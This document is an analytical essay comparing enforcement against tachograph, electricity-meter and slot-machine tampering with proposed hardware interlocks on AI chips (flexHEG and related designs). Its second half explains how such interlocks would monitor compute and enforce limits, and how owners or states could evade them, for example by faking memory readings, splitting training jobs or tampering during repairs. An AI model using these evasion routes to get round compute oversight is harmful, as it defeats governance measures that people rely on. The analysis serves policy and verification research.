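As an illustration, suppose a driver gains €50 a day by hiding his hours. Inspectors check 4.7 percent of working days, the EU average in 2021-2022, and find the fraud in one check out of five. The penalty at which he breaks even, in euros, is

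$$P = \frac{50}{0.047 \times 0.2} \approx 5{,}300$$

The €50 gain and the one-in-five detection rate are assumptions. If the driver gained twice as much, the penalty would have to be twice as high. If inspectors found the fraud twice as often, the penalty could be half as high.

Countries that check fewer days need higher penalties. The table applies the same assumptions to the European Commission's figures for the share of working days checked in 2021-2022.

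| | Working days checked | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 21.3% | €1,200 |
| Germany | 6.5% | €3,800 |
| EU average | 4.7% | €5,300 |
| Legal minimum | 3% | €8,300 |
| Ireland | 0.7% | €36,000 |
| Malta | 0.5% | €50,000 |

The true figure for a Maltese or Irish truck that works abroad is lower, because other countries' inspectors also check it. The true figure for Romania is probably higher, because its inspectors find so few offences that they may be missing more than four-fifths of the fraud.

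### When one check covers many days

The example assumes that each day is checked separately, but a roadside check covers about 19 of a driver's working days at once. If every check did so, inspectors could cover 4.7 percent of working days by checking each driver once every 404 working days. A driver who tampers every day gains about €20,200 in that time. If the inspector has a one in five chance of finding the fraud, a single penalty for all of it would have to be about €101,000 to cancel the gain. If the law instead penalises each of the 19 days separately, €5,300 a day is still enough.

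A driver who tampers only once still faces a 4.7 percent chance that a check will cover that day, so a single penalty of €5,300 is enough to deter him. Flat penalties therefore work much better against occasional cheats than against persistent ones. However, persistent tampering leaves more evidence, and if 19 falsified days raised the inspector's chance of finding the fraud to four in five, a flat penalty of about €25,000 would be enough to deter a persistent cheat.

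### Fines, immobilisation and licences in the EU

According to the European Commission, Malta's top fine for the most serious driving-time and tachograph offences in 2009 was €58.23, while Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland could each impose at least €5,000. If tampering gains a driver €50 a day, the Maltese fine would deter him only if he expected to be caught on at least 86 percent of the days he tampered. A fine of €5,000 is close to the break-even penalty for a single day, but far too small to deter someone who tampers every day. The Commission thought differences in wealth explained only part of the gap between countries.

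Who is punished also matters. In some countries, a driver who broke the tachograph rules on his employer's instructions faced a criminal penalty, while the company could not be held criminally liable. The company keeps most of the gain while the driver bears most of the risk, so even a severe penalty may not affect the person who makes the decision. A few countries also had penalties for customers and freight forwarders who set schedules that drivers could not legally meet, but the Commission found that nobody applied them.

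Only 15 of the 27 member states had laws that explicitly let inspectors immobilise a truck for these offences, and seven provided for prison. Immobilisation raises the penalty because the firm loses money at once, before any court ruling. It also raises the chance of a conviction by protecting the evidence. In the French cases, a driver left with his truck overnight could remove a defeat device before a workshop opened.

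Since December 2011, EU law has classed tachograph fraud among the most serious infringements a haulage firm can commit, and a firm can lose its licence for it. Unlike a fixed fine, losing a licence hurts a large firm more than a small one. A firm with 50 trucks can gain far more from tampering than an owner-driver, but it also has far more business to lose. In Nevada, losing their gaming licences was probably a heavier penalty for American Coin's owners than their $1 million fine, which came to about $3,300 for each machine that investigators alleged the company had altered.

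### More offences within reach

Some reforms let inspectors punish more offences. In Britain, roadside fines for drivers' hours offences rose nearly tenfold after March 2018, when examiners gained the power to fine drivers for offences from the previous 28 days. A driver who behaved as before could now receive several fines at a check where he would once have received one or none. The number of fines therefore can't show whether compliance improved, though it may have done so later as drivers learned of the change.

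National borders similarly limited inspectors. The European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods* summarises a regulation, in force since 22 May 2024, that lets a member state penalise tachograph offences it detects even if the driver committed them in another country. This matters for long-distance haulage because an inspector in Sweden may read a card that mostly records driving in Germany and Poland.

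Spain has gone further by treating false tachograph records as forgery of official documents. According to trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving*, this follows a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, and the sentence can be six months to three years in prison. In a recent case near Santiago de Compostela, officers saw a truck moving and then found that its tachograph was recording rest. They found a magnet near the gearbox, and a technical centre confirmed its effect on the tachograph. Investigators reported both the driver and the haulage firm's manager for suspected forgery.

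A manager can go to prison only if prosecutors prove that he took part in the tampering, ordered it or knowingly allowed it. That is a reasonable standard for a prison sentence, but it rewards managers who avoid finding out what their drivers do. An Italian court convicted a haulier who had forced drivers to use magnets and sentenced him to one year, one month and 20 days. In Poland the penalty for tampering with a tachograph ranges from three months to five years. Few offenders may ever receive the maximum sentence, so it is a poor guide to what they expect.

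### Sweden's law of August 2026

Sweden's new law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare* (2026), took effect on 1 August 2026. It punishes falsifying, blocking or deleting tachograph data with a fine or up to a year in prison. The same penalty applies to anyone who makes, possesses, distributes or sells equipment designed for this purpose. Using a vehicle that contains such equipment is also an offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the equipment was switched on when inspectors stopped the truck.

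The old rules set only a fine for tampering. According to the Swedish government's memorandum proposing the law, prosecutors could also charge some cases as data intrusion or forgery, which carry up to two years in prison, but similar cases had ended differently. The reform therefore made prison a regular option without raising the longest sentence a court could impose. For comparison, a Swedish driver who uses a radar detector can get up to six months in prison.

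Making tampering punishable by prison also gives the police more power to investigate, because Swedish law allows certain searches only when the suspected offence can lead to prison. This may be more useful than the sentence itself, since a year in prison does not deter someone who expects never to be prosecuted. According to the memorandum, Sweden prosecutes few people for manipulating tachographs, and the offence is probably far more common than prosecutions for it.

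The government considered administrative fees instead. The authorities can impose them on a company quickly and without proving intent, but the fees suit offences that an inspector can establish at the roadside. To prove tampering, investigators may have to seize the truck, have specialists examine it and question suspects, and Swedish law reserves these steps for suspected crimes. Companies still pay fees for other tachograph offences. The total from one inspection can't exceed SEK 800,000 or 1 percent of annual turnover. If the lower limit applies, a firm with a turnover of SEK 10 million would pay at most SEK 100,000, however many trucks were involved.

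Sweden's parliament kept search powers that the Council on Legislation had advised against, but made them narrower than the government first proposed. Only police officers may search for a borrowed card, though the memorandum would have let civilian vehicle inspectors do so too. Those inspectors may search a truck for tampering equipment if they have reasonable grounds and waiting would risk losing the evidence. Sweden was slow to legislate, since its transport agency had proposed a law against tachograph manipulation in 2018.

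### Malta's surcharge, sentences and amnesty

After about 1,000 altered electricity meters were found, Malta raised its surcharge for electricity theft from 10 percent to 200 percent of the value stolen. According to The Malta Independent, the surcharge is 400 percent for a second offence and 600 percent for a third. The customer must also pay for the stolen electricity, and Enemalta can refuse to restore the supply until the customer has paid in full.

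Under the old rule, a customer who stole €100 worth of electricity owed €110 if caught, so theft paid unless the chance of being caught was above 91 percent. Under the new rule he owes €300, so theft stops paying once that chance exceeds a third, or a fifth for a second offence. Even the new surcharge can't deter customers who believe that Enemalta catches fewer than one thief in three. These figures leave out the price of the altered meter and the threat of a criminal conviction.

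Courts also imposed criminal penalties. The table combines reports from The Malta Independent and MaltaToday, including MaltaToday's *Fourteen Enemalta clients charged with stealing €93,000 in electricity* and *Former Enemalta technician jailed over smart meter rigging*.

| Offender | What he admitted or the court found | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Tampering with about 250 meters | Two years in prison |
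| Another technician | Taking bribes to alter meters | Two and a half years in prison and a €10,000 fine |
| Meter fitter | Tampering with ten meters | Two years in prison and forfeiture of €3,000 |
| Middleman | Corruption and fraud | Two years, suspended, and a €12,565 fine |
| Engineer | Helping businesses bypass their meters | Nine months, suspended |
| Customer | Stealing electricity | Two years, suspended, and €400 to Enemalta |

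The man who altered ten meters received the same prison term as the man who altered about 250. MaltaToday reports that the magistrate in the smaller case refused to take the low number into account because corrupt officials could destroy public trust. Equal sentences strongly discourage altering a first meter, but they give a technician who has already altered ten little reason to stop. The two sentences aren't perfectly comparable, since the first technician's lawyer said his client had cooperated with the police.

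The middleman's fine equalled the money he had made, so it took away his profit without adding a financial penalty. He had volunteered information that led to a breakthrough in Enemalta's investigation, and the company told the court it had no interest in seeing him in prison.

Customers got the most lenient treatment. The authorities agreed not to prosecute them if they handed over their altered meters as evidence, and Enemalta dropped charges against several in return for testimony against the employees they had bribed. About 400 of the estimated 1,000 customers had come forward by the amnesty's deadline in April 2014, and about 60 percent of them were businesses. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk of prosecution once they think the authorities know about them, but weaker evidence that penalties deter people who still expect to go unnoticed.

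The leniency was probably sensible, because one installer could alter hundreds of meters and his customers were the best witnesses against him. But it may also lead future customers to expect another amnesty. Malta did prosecute some customers who stayed silent. Fourteen were charged with stealing a total of €93,000 worth of electricity, in amounts from €144 to almost €20,000. At least four were accused of stealing less than €1,200, the low end of the usual price for an altered meter, so they may have paid more for the alteration than they saved on electricity.

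Some charges failed in court. One householder received a 14-month suspended sentence in 2018, four years after the police charged him, but MaltaToday reports that an appeal court later overturned the conviction. In the engineer's case, according to MaltaToday, the court dismissed a corruption charge because the law that reorganised Enemalta transferred its obligations to a new company but didn't mention employees as representatives of the government.

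### Italy's €98 billion claim

Italian penalties for a single unconnected slot machine are moderate. L'Unione Sarda's *Illegal slot machines in the Sassari area, confiscated and fined €22,000* (2026) reports that police seized two machines at a private club and imposed penalties of about €11,000 each. If an unconnected machine gained its operator €50 a day, the operator would recover the penalty in 220 days. In 2010, inspectors checked 100,000 of Italy's 350,000 or so machines, or one check per machine every three and a half years. At that rate, an €11,000 penalty would cancel out a gain of less than €9 a day, even if inspectors recognised every unconnected machine they saw. The operator also loses the machine, and inspectors can catch more unconnected machines by choosing suspicious venues.

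The companies that ran the network faced much larger penalties. Ten of them held state concessions to connect machines to the central monitoring system, but many machines stayed unconnected. Gaming Intelligence's *Lottomatica & Snai to appeal Italian VLT court ruling* reports that the state first sought €98 billion from the ten companies. The case went to the Court of Auditors, which rules on losses to public funds.

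An open letter on francobampi.it quotes the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore as reporting a contractual penalty of €50 for every hour that a machine was unconnected, or €438,000 per machine per year. If this penalty accounted for the whole €98 billion claim, the claim would equal a year's penalties on about 224,000 machines, close to the government inquiry's estimate of 200,000. But the claim was more than six times the roughly €15.4 billion that players had put into all the connected machines in 2006, and the companies could not have paid it.

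In 2008, after the investigation had begun, the ministry reportedly cut the hourly penalty from €50 to five cents. The newspaper calculated that applying the new rate to the old offences would reduce the claim to a hundredth of its size, but those rates would reduce it to a thousandth, so one of the figures must be wrong. At five cents an hour, leaving a machine unconnected for a year would cost €438, which is a weak deterrent.

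In 2012 the court ordered the companies to pay about €2.5 billion. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the court also ordered the former head of the state monopolies administration to pay €6 million and its director of gaming to pay just over €2.5 million. Penalties for regulators are unusual for these devices, and they give officials a personal reason to enforce the rules.

The government then offered the companies a discount. Blitz Quotidiano's *Imu, maxi penali slot da pagare entro 15/11* describes a 2013 draft decree that would let them settle for at least a quarter of the sum they had been ordered to pay and was expected to raise €618.5 million. Six companies accepted. Blitz Quotidiano's *Condoni deludenti sul danno erariale*, which reprints an article from Il Sole 24 Ore, lists what they owed and paid.

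| Stage | Amount | Share of the first claim |
|---|---|---|
| First claim against all ten companies | €98 billion | 100% |
| Ordered in 2012 | About €2.5 billion | 2.6% |
| Part of that owed by the six that settled | €1.16 billion | 1.2% |
| Paid by those six | €349 million | 0.4% |

The court's prosecutor general, Salvatore Nottola, objected that the state had good reasons to continue the appeals and seek full compensation. He attributed the discount to the government's urgent need for money. The government used the proceeds to help pay for abolishing a property tax. BPlus, which owed €845 million, tried to settle for a tenth of that under an older law, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Slot-machine. Corallo di Bplus offre il 10% degli 845 mln di multa*.

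InterGame's *VLT operator fine overturned* reports that a court in Lazio completely overturned a separate €70 million fine over network connections, finding that the government had not proved any economic damage. The operators had blamed technical problems. Damage is especially hard to prove in such cases because the state has no record of what an unconnected machine took.

Even ordinary penalties can be hard to collect. Italian authorities recovered about €200 million, or 21 percent, of the €950 million that the Court of Auditors ordered people to repay over five years, excluding the slot-machine case. If a tampering fine were collected at the same rate, the €5,300 break-even penalty would have to be set at about €25,000.

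### Whether tampering fell

To find out whether a higher penalty reduces tampering, a government would have to measure prevalence before and after the change. Sweden had no such baseline when it proposed its law, and neither did the European Commission in 2011. Malta's unbilled electricity fell sharply by 2019, but the higher surcharge can't be credited with the whole drop, because the country also caught corrupt installers and introduced automatic readings.

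A useful study would also need to be large. If a new penalty cut the share of tampered trucks from 2 percent to 1 percent, inspectors would have to examine about 2,300 randomly chosen trucks before the change and another 2,300 afterwards to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At four hours per truck, that is more than 18,000 hours of workshop time. Comparing countries that changed their penalties with countries that did not would help rule out other causes, such as new tachographs, but would require even more inspections.

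## What a retrofitted AI chip interlock would consist of

AI chip interlocks exist only as designs and prototypes, so researchers can't yet make this kind of before-and-after comparison for them. The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a security system that would let chip owners prove how they had used their chips. Governments could also set rules that the system would enforce by blocking the chip.

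A flexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. The enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip so that the owner can't alter either of them or cut the link between them. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source so that people who distrust its manufacturer can inspect it. Because it is separate from the AI chip and much simpler, they could do this without seeing the chip's secret design.

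An earlier outline, *flexHEGs memo* (2024), set the standard that even highly sophisticated physical tampering should fail unless it leaves the device permanently inoperable. Petrie and his co-authors expect early versions to fall well short of that standard. These versions might rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and security cameras.

### Fitting one to an existing server

The designers consider the network card the most promising place for a retrofit. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, and much of the run's data has to pass through these cards. One common type of Nvidia server tray holds four accelerators and four network cards, which connect the tray to the rest of the data centre. A technician would replace the cards with ones that contain a guarantee processor, then close the tray inside a secure enclosure.

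In this type of server, the 72 accelerators in a rack also exchange data over a faster internal link, so a job that fits in one rack could bypass the network cards. This hardly matters for a limit on very large training runs. At the speed of Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, 72 accelerators would need 22 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Accelerators five times as fast would still need more than four years. Enforcing a rule about smaller jobs, such as a ban on running a particular model, would require other signals.

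The guarantee processor could get those signals from the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its built-in performance counters and its power consumption. Power consumption is hard to falsify without physical changes but gives only a rough idea of what the accelerator is calculating. Memory is much more informative, but the network card would read it through an interface on the accelerator, and the designers have not established how hard those readings would be to falsify.

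To check a complicated workload, the designers propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Ideally, it would match the speed of one of the 192 calculating units on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. The designers roughly estimate that the accelerator performs ten blocks of work a second. If the processor rechecked one block in 192 and the developer falsely declared one in 100, the processor would find a false declaration about every half-hour. The check works only if the processor has access to the real data.

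#### Blocking a forbidden workload

Suppose nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without approval. Before the job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority and receives the approved devices' public keys. It uses these to send those devices a temporary encryption key, so accelerators outside the approved group can't read the data. In a decentralised version, the processor looks up the public keys in a local table without contacting the authority.

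During the job, each device keeps a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. When device *i* receives data from device *j*, it also receives *j*'s counts, and for each source *s* it keeps the higher figure:

$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\,L_j(s)\big)$$

The sum of these counts is the total number of operations behind the data. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. A single running total would count the first accelerator's work twice and give 5,000, whereas a separate count for each accelerator gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the counts would take only about 30 megabytes.

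When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processor stops data from leaving. With a network-card retrofit, this would cut the accelerator off from the cluster, but the CPU in the same tray could presumably still give it work. To stop an accelerator completely, the interlock would have to control the only route by which data and instructions reach it.

A developer could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new job as if it were ordinary data. To discourage this, the designers propose delaying outside data, perhaps for three months, unless an auditor has approved it. A developer who split 10²⁷ operations into ten jobs of 10²⁶ would then face at least 27 months of delay, because ten jobs have nine gaps between them. The designers calculate at least 30 months, but 27 is still long enough to discourage most developers.

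#### Reports, updates and licences

The guarantee processor reports by signing a certificate with a private key. The certificate might state that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. For more thorough checks, the device could store fingerprints of the accelerator's memory taken at random moments. The developer would later give an auditor the full memory contents from those moments, which would have to match the fingerprints.

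New rules would arrive as software updates. The guarantee processor would install an update only if enough of the authorised parties, such as three governments out of five, had signed it. The accelerator would need a licence to make sure that owners install updates. The licence would expire, for example after three months, and would set the oldest software version allowed. An owner could therefore ignore a new rule for up to three months, whereas the owner of a smart tachograph can put off a security update for up to two years.

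Licences also let their issuer shut down other people's chips. One safeguard would be a minimum set of permitted uses, probably at reduced speed, that no update could remove. But if this minimum version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the chip owners' cooperation.

#### Detecting that someone has opened the enclosure

A tamper-resistant enclosure could have a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. If someone broke the mesh, sensors inside would detect the change in its electrical properties, and the system would erase the private key so the device could no longer sign certificates. A battery would keep the sensors running if someone cut the power. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

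If the device only records, erasing the key is enough. If the device also enforces a limit, the owner could still benefit from using the accelerator without the device, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently. False alarms would then be expensive. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in enclosures of four would have 250 false alarms a year and lose 1,000 accelerators.

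Repairs are a more common problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. At a similar rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have a hardware fault about every five weeks. A restart fixes some faults, but others would give technicians a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. The designers suggest sealing in spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per accelerator, so its walls must either let air or liquid through or carry the heat across.

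### From software to the chip itself

The network card is roughly in the middle of the range. The table lists the options from least to most integrated, with the designers' estimates of when each could be in use. The estimate of two to four years assumes the parts fit into modern servers without much trouble.

| Where the rules run | What has to change | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU | The owner installs monitoring software | Near term | The owner can run other software, and physical tampering may defeat it |
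| Existing processors in the server | The manufacturer signs a software update | 2-4 years | It depends on the manufacturer, and the processors may not be secure enough |
| Server control module | The owner replaces a plug-in module | 2-4 years | It is off the main data path, so false readings are easier to feed to it |
| Network card | The owner replaces the card | 2-4 years | It misses traffic inside the rack |
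| Memory or a chip beside the accelerator | The manufacturer redesigns the package | New accelerators | It does nothing for accelerators already in use |
| The accelerator itself | The manufacturer redesigns the chip | New accelerators | It needs the most cooperation from the chip designer |

The software option can show that a certain program ran on a certain machine, but it can't stop the owner from running a different program. The designers think it might be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

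Any security chip outside the accelerator relies on a connection that an attacker may be able to reach, like the tachograph's cable. Computer makers already have this problem with the separate chips that record which software a server started with. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), an industry draft, describes a technique for protecting that connection against inserted devices.

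At the other extreme, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading many small security blocks throughout the accelerator. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation reduces it by one, and at zero the block stops the circuit it controls, much as a prepayment meter cuts off the electricity. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This should be much harder than replacing a network card, but the design cannot be used as a retrofit.

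#### What development would cost

The flexHEG designers put the cost of a working retrofit at $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2-10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12-44 |
| Logging and checking the accelerator's operations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks against the rules | 14 or more |

The total is between 52 and 92 person-years, or somewhat more. Even at 52 person-years, $10 million would provide only about $190,000 per person-year for salaries, equipment and making test chips, which looks too little. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by flexHEG's co-designers Ammann and Dalrymple for the American think tank IFP, proposes a budget of about $30 million over three years for a mature prototype, which the industry would then have to turn into a product.

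These budgets cover development but not the cost of equipping every accelerator. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use an illustrative figure of 5 percent of the accelerator's cost for that equipment. This might rise to 10 percent, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 accelerator, if two rival groups of countries each supplied a guarantee processor and an enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other. Each group would then need to trust only its own parts.

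### Who might try to defeat it

How secure the device must be depends on who owns the accelerators. The designers mainly consider a government overseeing companies in its own country and states checking one another's compliance with a treaty. In both cases, they assume that the attacker wants to avoid being caught.

| | Domestic oversight | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An AI developer | A state |
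| People | A few trusted employees | Possibly hundreds of specialists |
| Methods | Secretly bought software flaws, unclear rules, tampering with a few devices | All of these, plus advanced laboratory tools and sabotage during manufacture |
| Main risk to the attacker | Whistleblowers and random inspections | Foreign intelligence agencies and inspections |

A company could claim that a few missing accelerators were lost, but it would have trouble hiding large-scale tampering. If it had tampered with 10 percent of its enclosures, and inspectors examined 100 at random with a 50 percent chance of recognising tampering in each one they find, they would miss all of it less than 1 percent of the time. If it had tampered with only one in 1,000, they would miss it about 95 percent of the time. The company would need many accelerators to break a limit on large training runs, but a thief who wants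 to copy a model may need to open only one enclosure.

The assumption that a company could trust only a few employees with the secret may be too optimistic. The designers themselves cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which dozens of employees took part.

A state has more people and better tools, and its employees may consider the work patriotic. Aarne and Petrie add that it could divert accelerators to a secret data centre and tamper with them where inspectors can't reach them. The designers think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they don't know how much time and money each device would take. This matters because a method that takes a laboratory several weeks per enclosure is little use to someone who needs 10,000 accelerators.

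A state that has openly abandoned a treaty would be even harder to stop. It no longer needs to hide its tampering, so seals and inspections lose their value, and it could set up a production line to disable the devices. Only an enclosure that destroys the accelerator when tampered with would be much of an obstacle.

### Separate verification hardware in data centres

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues start with a simpler device. They propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that all the states involved have verified. This shared data centre would run computations that reveal whether a state is following the rules without exposing its secrets. Aarne contributed to both this report and flexHEG, and the two proposals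 have a lot in common.

The main difference is where the complicated work takes place. A flexHEG needs a capable and trustworthy processor next to every accelerator or group of accelerators. In the Oxford scheme, the device in each data centre can be simpler, which should make it easier to inspect. The states can also concentrate their strictest security on one site. If the devices only record, they can't shut down a data centre by mistake, but other states would learn about a forbidden training run only afterwards and would have to respond through diplomacy or sanctions.

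Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, developers could bypass devices installed only in the largest data centres. They conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about data centre computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Their timetable is somewhat longer than the two to four years for a flexHEG retrofit, but it covers treaties between states, while the first flexHEGs might be good enough only for domestic use.

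### What existed by late 2026

FlexHEG's supporters demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and two philanthropic funders gave related projects about $4 million that month. One prototype monitored accelerators by measuring their power consumption in detail. A team listed in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology start-ups, says it has shown prototypes of tamper-resistant hardware that can enforce policies and has raised philanthropic seed funding. Even so, progress on complete flexHEGs seems to have stalled by early 2026.

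Companies have made more progress on enclosures, which they can also sell as protection against theft. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that fit existing servers. In a recruitment post by jonathan h, the company claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to chips. Another start-up, Earendil, is working on hardware that would destroy itself when someone tampers with it. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, described experiments in destroying an accelerator with commercially available products and called their approach immediately deployable.

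Some of the other parts exist, but for different purposes. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) describes an open-source design for the server control module. Other engineers could save time by adapting it, but Antmicro did not design it to enforce rules on AI. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a military project that comes closer to an interlock. A team led by Northrop Grumman is combining an Nvidia accelerator with a security component that must determine that the surroundings are safe before the accelerator can process critical information. The device's owner wants it to work, so the project won't show how well it would resist an owner trying to defeat it.

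Commercial demand has the same limitation. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* reports that AI companies are increasingly interested in hardware security, and are hiring for it, because it could protect their models from thieves. Ammann and Dalrymple still doubt that the industry will build verification hardware on its own. Both claims can be true, since a company has much more reason to pay for an enclosure that keeps out thieves than for one that keeps out its own engineers.

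No independent test of a complete AI chip interlock seems to have appeared by late 2026. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level of a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The certificate is good evidence that an enclosure can protect a whole server's secret keys from physical attack, but it doesn't cover whether someone could feed a guarantee processor false data or run a forbidden job undetected. Researchers continue to break the protections in ordinary secure processors, as with the DDRop attack on Intel and AMD chips that The Hacker News (2026) reported in September.

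## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Without tests of complete AI chip interlocks, researchers have to rely on comparisons with other technologies. Most choose nuclear inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these comparisons, including those with chemical weapons treaties and the rules that make banks identify their customers. Few AI governance authors seem to have compared interlocks with tachographs, electricity meters or slot machines.

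Ansari thinks nuclear inspection sets the right standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to make cheating hard to hide rather than impossible, and Ansari argues that an attack on an AI chip should likewise leave evidence that inspectors can find. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because radiation detectors at a border can find uranium but not chips, and the IAEA depends on a country's consent and cannot switch off the country's reactors. Nuclear inspection is also poor evidence of how often technicians would take bribes from the owners they serve, and the older sealed devices are more useful for estimating that.

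*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) and *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* both draw favourable comparisons with Apple's control over which apps an iPhone can run and Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining with some of its gaming chips. These examples show that manufacturers can sell restricted devices in large numbers. They are weaker evidence that the restrictions would stop a determined owner, because most phone owners have little to gain from defeating them.

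Ansari draws a less encouraging lesson from smartcards and payment terminals, where protecting a chip against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage takes space, power and design effort. The proposal to spread small off-switches across an AI chip allows about 40,000 transistors per switch, which Ansari considers tight once designers add these protections.

### Where the old failures could recur

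| Failure in the older devices | Counterpart in an AI chip interlock | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| False movement fed to a genuine motion sensor | False signals about what the chip is calculating | Inspectors can repeat a calculation but not a journey |
| Swapped trucks, hidden game boards, cables around meters | Undeclared chips and jobs split between owners | A few thousand chips in one place can be enough to break the rule |
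| Corrupt workshops and meter installers | Whoever fits, repairs and reseals the enclosures | AI hardware needs repairs much more often |
| Ageing encryption and expiring keys | Software updates and licences | AI chips become outdated within years |
| Fines that are too low or that nobody collects | Owners who are states or have a state's protection | No court may have power over the owner |

The guarantee processor, like a tachograph's vehicle unit, could correctly sign a record based on false input. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) acknowledges that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake memory readings that pass through several components before reaching a retrofitted processor. Signals that stay inside the chip are much harder to alter.

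Other signals are also unproven against cheating. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but the owners in those tests were not trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested the programs on owners who are trying to.

A second record would help, as toll data did with trucks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the data that pass between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust each chip. A training run is also much harder to invent than a truck journey. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer has to provide a record of the training run that would exactly reproduce the memory fingerprints its chips have saved, whereas a haulier only has to invent a plausible journey.

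Bypasses are harder to prevent. Ansari cites an analysis in which someone hides the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² each. The report of each job would be accurate, as were the paper charts of the two drivers who swapped trucks at Penrith. Interlocks that share their counts could add the jobs together, but only if every chip has an interlock. Aarne and Petrie expect large stocks of recent chips without interlocks to remain in use, and propose a census followed by retrofits for some of them. While both kinds of chip are in use, an owner could divide work between them, as hauliers did with digital and analogue trucks.

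The people who fit and repair the enclosures would be in the same position as tachograph workshops. Petrie and Aarne note that a retrofit may need extra supply-chain security because it is added after manufacture. For factories, Aarne and Petrie propose background checks, on-site inspectors from rival countries and thorough tests of one finished device in 1,000. Those tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. They would not catch a technician who tampers with an enclosure during a repair years later. Catching that technician would require something like the Dutch practice of ordering a second calibration at random.

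Ageing encryption should be a smaller problem for AI chips than it was for tachographs. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, whereas South Africa's meters had to keep working for decades. But old chips still work and may be powerful enough for someone to use them to break a stricter rule. Shavit warns that owners might put off a required update until just before an inspection. Expiring licences would discourage this, but only on chips that still enforce them, just as South Africa's key change didn't affect homes that had bypassed their meters.

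The lessons about penalties may carry over least well. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US export agency can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. If the owner is a state, other states can impose sanctions or refuse to renew its chips' licences. Refusing a licence needs no trial, and nobody has to collect money, as Italy struggled to do with its €98 billion claim. For the same reason, Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one foreign government switch off their chips.

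### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument is that tampering should be at least as common with AI chips as with tachographs, because chip owners will have a motive to tamper, physical access to the interlock, and far more money and skill than hauliers.

**Motive.** Almost any haulage firm can gain from longer driving hours, but a limit on very large training runs affects only the few organisations that could afford such runs. A university with 500 chips would have little reason to evade the limit. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect powerful models to give some organisations a strong incentive to cheat. They also warn that developers who suspect their rivals of cheating may fear falling behind if they obey the rules. Honest hauliers face similar pressure from competitors who overwork their drivers.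 A large AI company also has much more to lose than an owner-driver, so the case for a strong motive to tamper is most convincing for states and for companies that expect a state to protect them.

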